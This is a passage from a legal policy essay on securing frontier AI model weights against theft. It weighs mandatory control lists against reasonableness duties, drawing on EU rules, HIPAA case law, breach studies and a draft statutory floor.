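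In the EU, the developer would have to report the theft, because the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Commission's guidance and the Code of Practice don't bind companies or courts, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls them the most authoritative reading short of a ruling. The Code gives signatories five days to report a theft of weights. The developer would then have to do most of the explaining. Its Security Goal had to cover insiders, and its registry was supposed to account for every stored copy, so the AI Office would ask why a 500-gigabyte file was missing from the registry. To fine the developer, the Commission would still have to show an infringement that could survive a challenge in the Court of Justice. The maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or $60 million.

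A fixed list produces the most one-sided outcomes. If it required only encryption, multi-factor authentication and access logs, the developer had all three and the attorney general has no case. If it also required two people to approve every copy, "including compressed or partial copies", the log proves the violation and only the size of the penalty is in dispute. The state could also have enforced that rule before the theft. An inspector could have asked any engineer on the team to try making a copy alone and found the flaw months earlier.

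The order changes with the facts, however. The table runs the same four laws through two other situations.

| | Weights on a server with a default password, nothing stolen yet | Foreign intelligence service uses an unknown software flaw against a well-protected developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's clause | No penalty without an imminent threat, though a court might order a fix | Experts argue about whether more protection was reasonable; the developer probably wins |
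| Framework duty | Breach only if the framework promised something better | No breach if the developer kept its promises |
| EU duty and Code | The Commission can act before any theft | Depends on whether the developer should have planned for states |
| List that names multi-factor authentication | Breach on the first day | No breach |

The list of controls works best against the default password, where the framework duty may have no effect. The list requires nothing more of a developer that has complied with it, so only the two general duties leave room to ask whether the developer should have done more to protect against the intelligence service.

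### How often does the question come up?

Kaplow's 1992 article compares rules and standards by what they cost. With a rule, lawmakers work out once what careful conduct is, whereas with a standard, every company that wants to comply pays for its own guess, and a court has to work out the answer again when it judges one of them. A rule is therefore worth writing when many people often face the same question.

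Take some invented figures. Studying the subject and writing a list of controls costs the government $5 million, while writing "reasonable protections" costs $200,000. A company spends $20,000 a year checking itself against the list, or $150,000 a year on lawyers and consultants who try to tell it what "reasonable" means. The list costs $4.8 million more to write and saves each company $130,000 a year, so it pays for itself when

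companies × years > $4,800,000 ÷ $130,000 ≈ 37

If the law covers 3,000 lenders, the list breaks even in less than a week. A law on model weights would cover far fewer companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, estimates that there are roughly five frontier labs, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published safety policies. With twelve companies the list breaks even after about three years, and with five after more than seven. A list of approved programs would be out of date long before then, but a requirement that two people approve each copy probably wouldn't be. On these figures, Kaplow's test therefore allows a short list of measures that go out of date slowly and rejects a long one.

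The small number of developers and thefts would usually favor a standard, because there is little point in writing detailed rules that will rarely be applied. But a standard in Kaplow's sense gets its content from the cases that apply it. California's attorney general had 657 breaches to learn from in 2016. If one theft of weights a decade led to a judgment, and each judgment settled one disputed control, courts would need a century to settle ten. The first judge would also have to do most of the study that the legislature had avoided, relying on the evidence that two opposing companies or agencies chose to present.

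Legal costs are also small next to the possible harm. If a theft would do $10 billion of damage, a list of required controls that lowered the yearly chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10 million a year, more than twice the extra cost of writing it. Kaplow's argument that people follow a law more closely when they can find out cheaply what it requires therefore matters more for weights than the rest of his article. That argument would normally be weaker for frontier developers, who can afford any lawyer they like, but lawyers don't help much here because no court has said what a reasonableness standard requires for weights.

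Each developer knows its own systems and costs better than a legislature does, and a reasonableness standard has the advantage of letting it use that knowledge. But the developer can also use that knowledge to exaggerate, by telling a court that a control it never wanted would have stopped all research.

### Arguments for lists

The best argument for a list of required controls is that it can be enforced before anything is stolen. Stolen weights can't be recalled, so a duty that is defined only after a theft comes too late to protect that model. A list also gives simpler notice, since a developer that had read "no employee may copy the weights alone" could not complain, as Wyndham did, that nobody had told it what the law required.

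Recent incidents suggest that basic security precautions still need enforcing, even at wealthy companies. McKinney and Python (2026) write in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that some of the largest technology companies failed to take basic precautions when testing models on systems connected to the internet, and that poor monitoring meant developers noticed most of the resulting breaches long afterwards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was writing about AI agents that broke into other people's websites, not about theft of model weights, but poor monitoring is the same failing in both cases.

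In September, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argued in *EFF to Lawmakers* that stronger sandboxing and monitoring, both old practices, could have prevented or reduced the Hugging Face attack. They do not conclude that Congress should write a long list of controls. They want new law to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies do not take "unreasonable risks with the public's security". That is a reasonableness standard based on established practice. It would work well for the engineer's 20 nights, but it would help less with confidential computing or limits on outgoing data, where there is no established practice to point to.

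Few advocates call for compulsory minimums specifically for weights. A coalition letter to the Senate of September 16, 2026, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, comes close. It asks that the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory, binding and enforceable safety standards, with compulsory independent audits, and that states stay free to add their own. It mentions companies' security commitments but not weights. The drafters of the EU Code came closer when they proposed RAND's SL3 as a minimum, but they dropped it. In older comments to the White House's cyber office, the privacy group EPIC suggested immediately publishing the controls that nearly everybody accepts and leaving the contested ones for more discussion, an approach that would also suit weights.

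### Arguments against them

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, takes the opposite view from the coalition. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a strong argument. A list of controls written in 2024 would not have covered AI agents that work inside a company with an employee's permissions. Even two-person approval, which looks durable, would provide little protection if the second person let an agent click "approve".

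Numerical requirements go out of date fastest. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* describes an alarming rise over six months in how quickly AI systems find flaws in old software. A requirement to install critical updates within 30 days looked strict a few years ago, but would now leave a developer exposed for most of a month.

But the objection is much weaker for a register of copies, and a framework can go out of date as well, with only its author able to replace it. Transparency also protects the weights only to the extent that somebody reacts to what a developer publishes. Customers can compare prices and speed, but few of them could tell a good security section from a poor one, and the developer may redact it. Bailey calls transparency a starting point, and the engineer's theft suggests its limits, because the result depended entirely on which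 sentence the developer had chosen to write.

Critics also worry that a published list helps attackers. A thief who knew that alarms go off at 50 gigabytes a night could stay under that limit. That is a good reason to put thresholds in a confidential filing instead of the statute, but it hardly applies to the controls themselves. A control that works only while attackers don't know about it is a poor choice for a list. A spy gains little from learning that two people must approve a copy, and RAND and the EU have already published far more detail than a statute would contain.

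The remaining complaint is box-ticking, where companies do what the text requires but ignore its purpose. American hospitals are a good example.

### A hospital, a laptop and "a mechanism"

In 2012 someone stole a laptop containing the records of 29,021 patients from a faculty member at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. A trainee then lost a USB drive on the way home, and a visiting researcher lost another in 2013. None of the three devices was encrypted. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fined the center $4,348,000, partly for breaking a rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, requiring hospitals to "implement a mechanism to encrypt" electronic patient records.

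The Fifth Circuit threw out the penalty in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021). The center had a written policy that portable devices must be encrypted, gave staff a tool for doing so, and trained them to use it, and the court held that this was the mechanism the regulation required. The regulation set no standard for how well the mechanism had to work or how strictly the center had to enforce it, and the judges would not add one. They gave the example of a hospital that pays for military-grade encryption on a million USB drives, three of which leave the factory unencrypted by accident. On the government's reading, that hospital would also have broken the rule.

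HHS had also accused the center of "disclosing" the records. The regulation defined disclosure with verbs such as "release" and "transfer", and the court held that an organization does neither when someone steals from it. A statute that forbade developers to "release or transfer" their weights without permission would therefore probably not cover theft. The judges also objected that HHS had not fined another hospital that lost an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients. A regulator supervising half a dozen developers could more easily treat them consistently, and any inconsistency would be harder to hide.

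The law professor Daniel Solove agreed with some of this but called the court's reading of the encryption rule ridiculous, because a tool that nobody knew about or could use would satisfy it (TeachPrivacy (2021)). He thought the court should have read the rule as requiring a "reasonably effective" mechanism. That reading would not have decided the case for HHS, but the parties would then have argued about how well the center had trained its staff and how awkward the tool was to use.

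The engineer's employer could borrow the center's defence. If a list required developers to "implement a process for two-person approval", this developer had one, and on the Fifth Circuit's approach even a flawed process would comply. The drafter could instead demand a result, so that no employee is able to copy the weights alone. The developer would then be liable for every software fault that allowed such copying, however careful it had been, and the court treated that kind of liability as the unattractive alternative. The drafter could also require each item on the list to be "reasonably effective", as Solove would. Experts would then dispute each item, but those disputes would be narrower than one about security in general. An expert can judge whether an approval system that ignores compressed copies is reasonably effective much more confidently than whether a company's whole defence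 against spies was reasonable.

Requiring a result is probably better for two-person approval, because the developer can easily test the result and a fine can take account of an honest fault. Requiring a result would be unfair for anything the developer can't test, such as whether its background checks have kept out every spy.

### When flexible items become compulsory

The hospital could also, in principle, have declined to encrypt, because HIPAA's security rule classed encryption as an "addressable" specification rather than a "required" one. If an addressable measure is not reasonable and appropriate for an organization, the organization must document why and adopt a reasonable and appropriate equivalent, as Covington's *HHS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Update the HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) explains.

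In January 2025 HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposed to end the distinction between "required" and "addressable" specifications and make all of them compulsory, with limited exceptions. According to Covington, the department feared that some organizations took "addressable" to mean optional. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *HIPAA Security Rule Proposed Changes in 2025* (2025), thought the proposal might go too far in requiring encryption in practically all cases. HHS estimated the first-year cost at about $9.3 billion, according to the National Law Review. The Review also noted that a freeze on new regulations, ordered two weeks after publication, left the proposal's fate unclear.

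The misunderstanding arose because an organization that skipped an addressable measure kept its written reasons in its own files, where nobody else would read them unless there was an investigation. The EU Code lets signatories replace a listed measure on much the same terms, but they have to send the justification to the AI Office. New York's financial rule requires a named officer to sign each exception and renew it every year. A law on model weights that allowed exceptions would need at least one of these requirements, and with so few developers it could easily have both.

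Cost is also a smaller worry than it was for HIPAA. The $9.3 billion falls on a whole sector, including small medical practices with no security staff. A law on weights would apply to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

### Does either kind of law reduce breaches?

The evidence is thin and mostly old. David Thaw's *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (2014) comes closest to answering the question. Thaw used interviews with security chiefs and counts of reported breaches to compare two kinds of law. Federal rules for health care and finance make each organization assess its own risks and write its own plan. State breach notification laws are more directive in effect, because they excuse companies that encrypt and so push everyone towards one control. Thaw concluded that combining the two was better than using either alone.

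That supports a combined law, but with large reservations. Hospitals and banks differ from other companies in many ways besides the rules they must follow. Notification laws also produced many of the breach reports that Thaw counted, so a rise might only mean that companies had begun to disclose breaches. And a duty to notify customers is very different from a list of technical controls.

Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied a single control, encryption, in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011). They found no drop in publicized data losses at American hospitals that used encryption software, and an increase in losses caused by dishonest insiders or missing equipment. Hospitals that expected trouble may have been the first to buy the software, which would explain part of the result. The result still fits the engineer's case, because encryption doesn't stop someone who is allowed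 to open the file, and a company may relax its other precautions once it uses encryption.

A short list of basic controls looks better in Britain, where the government certifies organizations that have five technical controls, including firewalls, prompt updates and limits on who has access. The government says that certified organizations make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Organizations that seek certification are surely more careful to begin with, so the controls explain only part of the difference, and nobody knows how much.

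Compelling companies to invest in security may also weaken the benefit. Juhee Kwon and M. Eric Johnson (2014) found that, among American health-care organizations, security spending before a breach was linked to fewer failures later, but outside pressure reduced the effect. A company that chooses its own measures presumably puts them where they are needed.

Disclosure, AEI's preferred starting point, has the clearest estimate of its effect. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) used differences in when states adopted breach notification laws to estimate that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The effect is real but modest, and it came from laws that made companies tell people about actual breaches. The state AI laws require much less disclosure.

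All of these studies concern common attacks on ordinary organizations, where there are thousands of cases to average. They provide some evidence about careless employees and criminals after easy money, but almost none about a government that wants one particular file.

### A short floor with a general duty above it

The obvious compromise is to make a few controls compulsory, keep a general duty above them, and have an agency revise the floor. Leaving out encryption and logins, which hardly anybody disputes, it might read:

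> A developer shall keep a register of every copy of its model weights, including partial and compressed copies. It shall ensure that no one person can make a copy or send one out of its systems. Every week, an employee who does not work with the weights shall review the access records. Every year, an outside team with an ordinary engineer's login shall try to take the weights. The developer shall also take reasonable care to protect its weights against the attackers it should expect, including states. Compliance with the first four requirements does not by itself show reasonable care.

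The engineer's employer would have violated the second sentence from the day the program first worked, and the outside team would have had a fair chance of finding the gap before the engineer did. The weekly review might have come too late, however. By the end of the first week the thief would have taken 175 gigabytes, more than a third of the compressed file. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights may be enough to be dangerous, and the thief would have had that much on the fifth night. The review should have been daily or automatic. A drafter can easily get a detail like this wrong, and a legislature might need years to correct it, which is the main reason to have an agency set such details.

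The foreign intelligence service in the table would come under the second paragraph. An attorney general would rarely win such a case, and a developer with excellent security should not be penalized when a government defeats it. The general duty would still cover a developer that met the minimum requirements but ignored a written warning from its own security staff, or one that knew a state was trying to recruit its engineers and did nothing.

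Lawmakers must separately decide who has to prove whether the developer was careful. After a theft, the developer has the logs, the code and access to the witnesses. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has proposed a rebuttable presumption of negligence for harm caused by some advanced systems, so that the company has to show it took care. Applying that presumption to every theft of weights would be harsh on the developer if an intelligence service stole them, because the developer would have to prove that no reasonable measure would have stopped an attack it may not fully understand. It would be fairer to presume negligence only where the developer had violated one of the minimum required controls, in line with the Sedona Conference's suggestion for specific legal controls in general.

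The draft's last sentence is there because a legal minimum tends to become the most a company will do. Once its lawyers can show that it did everything on the list, a budget for anything more is hard to defend. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care but not as proof, and the sentence would preserve that approach. Developers would probably ask for immunity in return for accepting a minimum standard. When some senators proposed limiting liability and state enforcement for technology firms in a telecommunications security bill, EPIC called the proposal dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology wants liability for severe harm "with no blanket safe harbor" as the backstop to federal testing. Immunity from enforcement by the attorney general would hurt the public most, since damages suits may be rare anyway.

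The agency is the weakest part of the design. The FTC took five years from the start of its review to add a list of controls to its rule for lenders, and NIST's controls for AI developers are still a proposal. In a paper on a plan for mandatory federal testing before models are released, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would bind developers only as far as the agency had the capacity to test, because they could release a model if the agency missed its deadline. Requests for exceptions to a floor raise the same problem. An agency with too few engineers will approve everything if unanswered requests are granted by default, but if they are denied by default, developers will be stuck with requirements that no longer make sense and will start to ignore them.

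The small number of developers helps with this. The same institute thinks that with about five labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A team of 20 or 30 people could know each company's systems well, visit every year and rewrite an item when it stopped working. Developers would want to hire the same people, so Congress would have to fund salaries close to what the developers pay. In *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, Tews (2026) doubts that agencies have the capacity to carry out President Trump's June 2026 executive order, which only sets up a voluntary framework. A compulsory one would need more staff.

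A floor could build on existing legislation. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, would let the department require actual controls. States could add the same paragraph to their framework laws, which would keep AEI's transparency and prevent developers from promising next to nothing. The first version should probably include only what EPIC called broadly accepted controls. RAND's experts have not agreed that limits on outgoing data work, so those limits would have to stay under the general duty for now, and a developer without them would be judged on its reasons.
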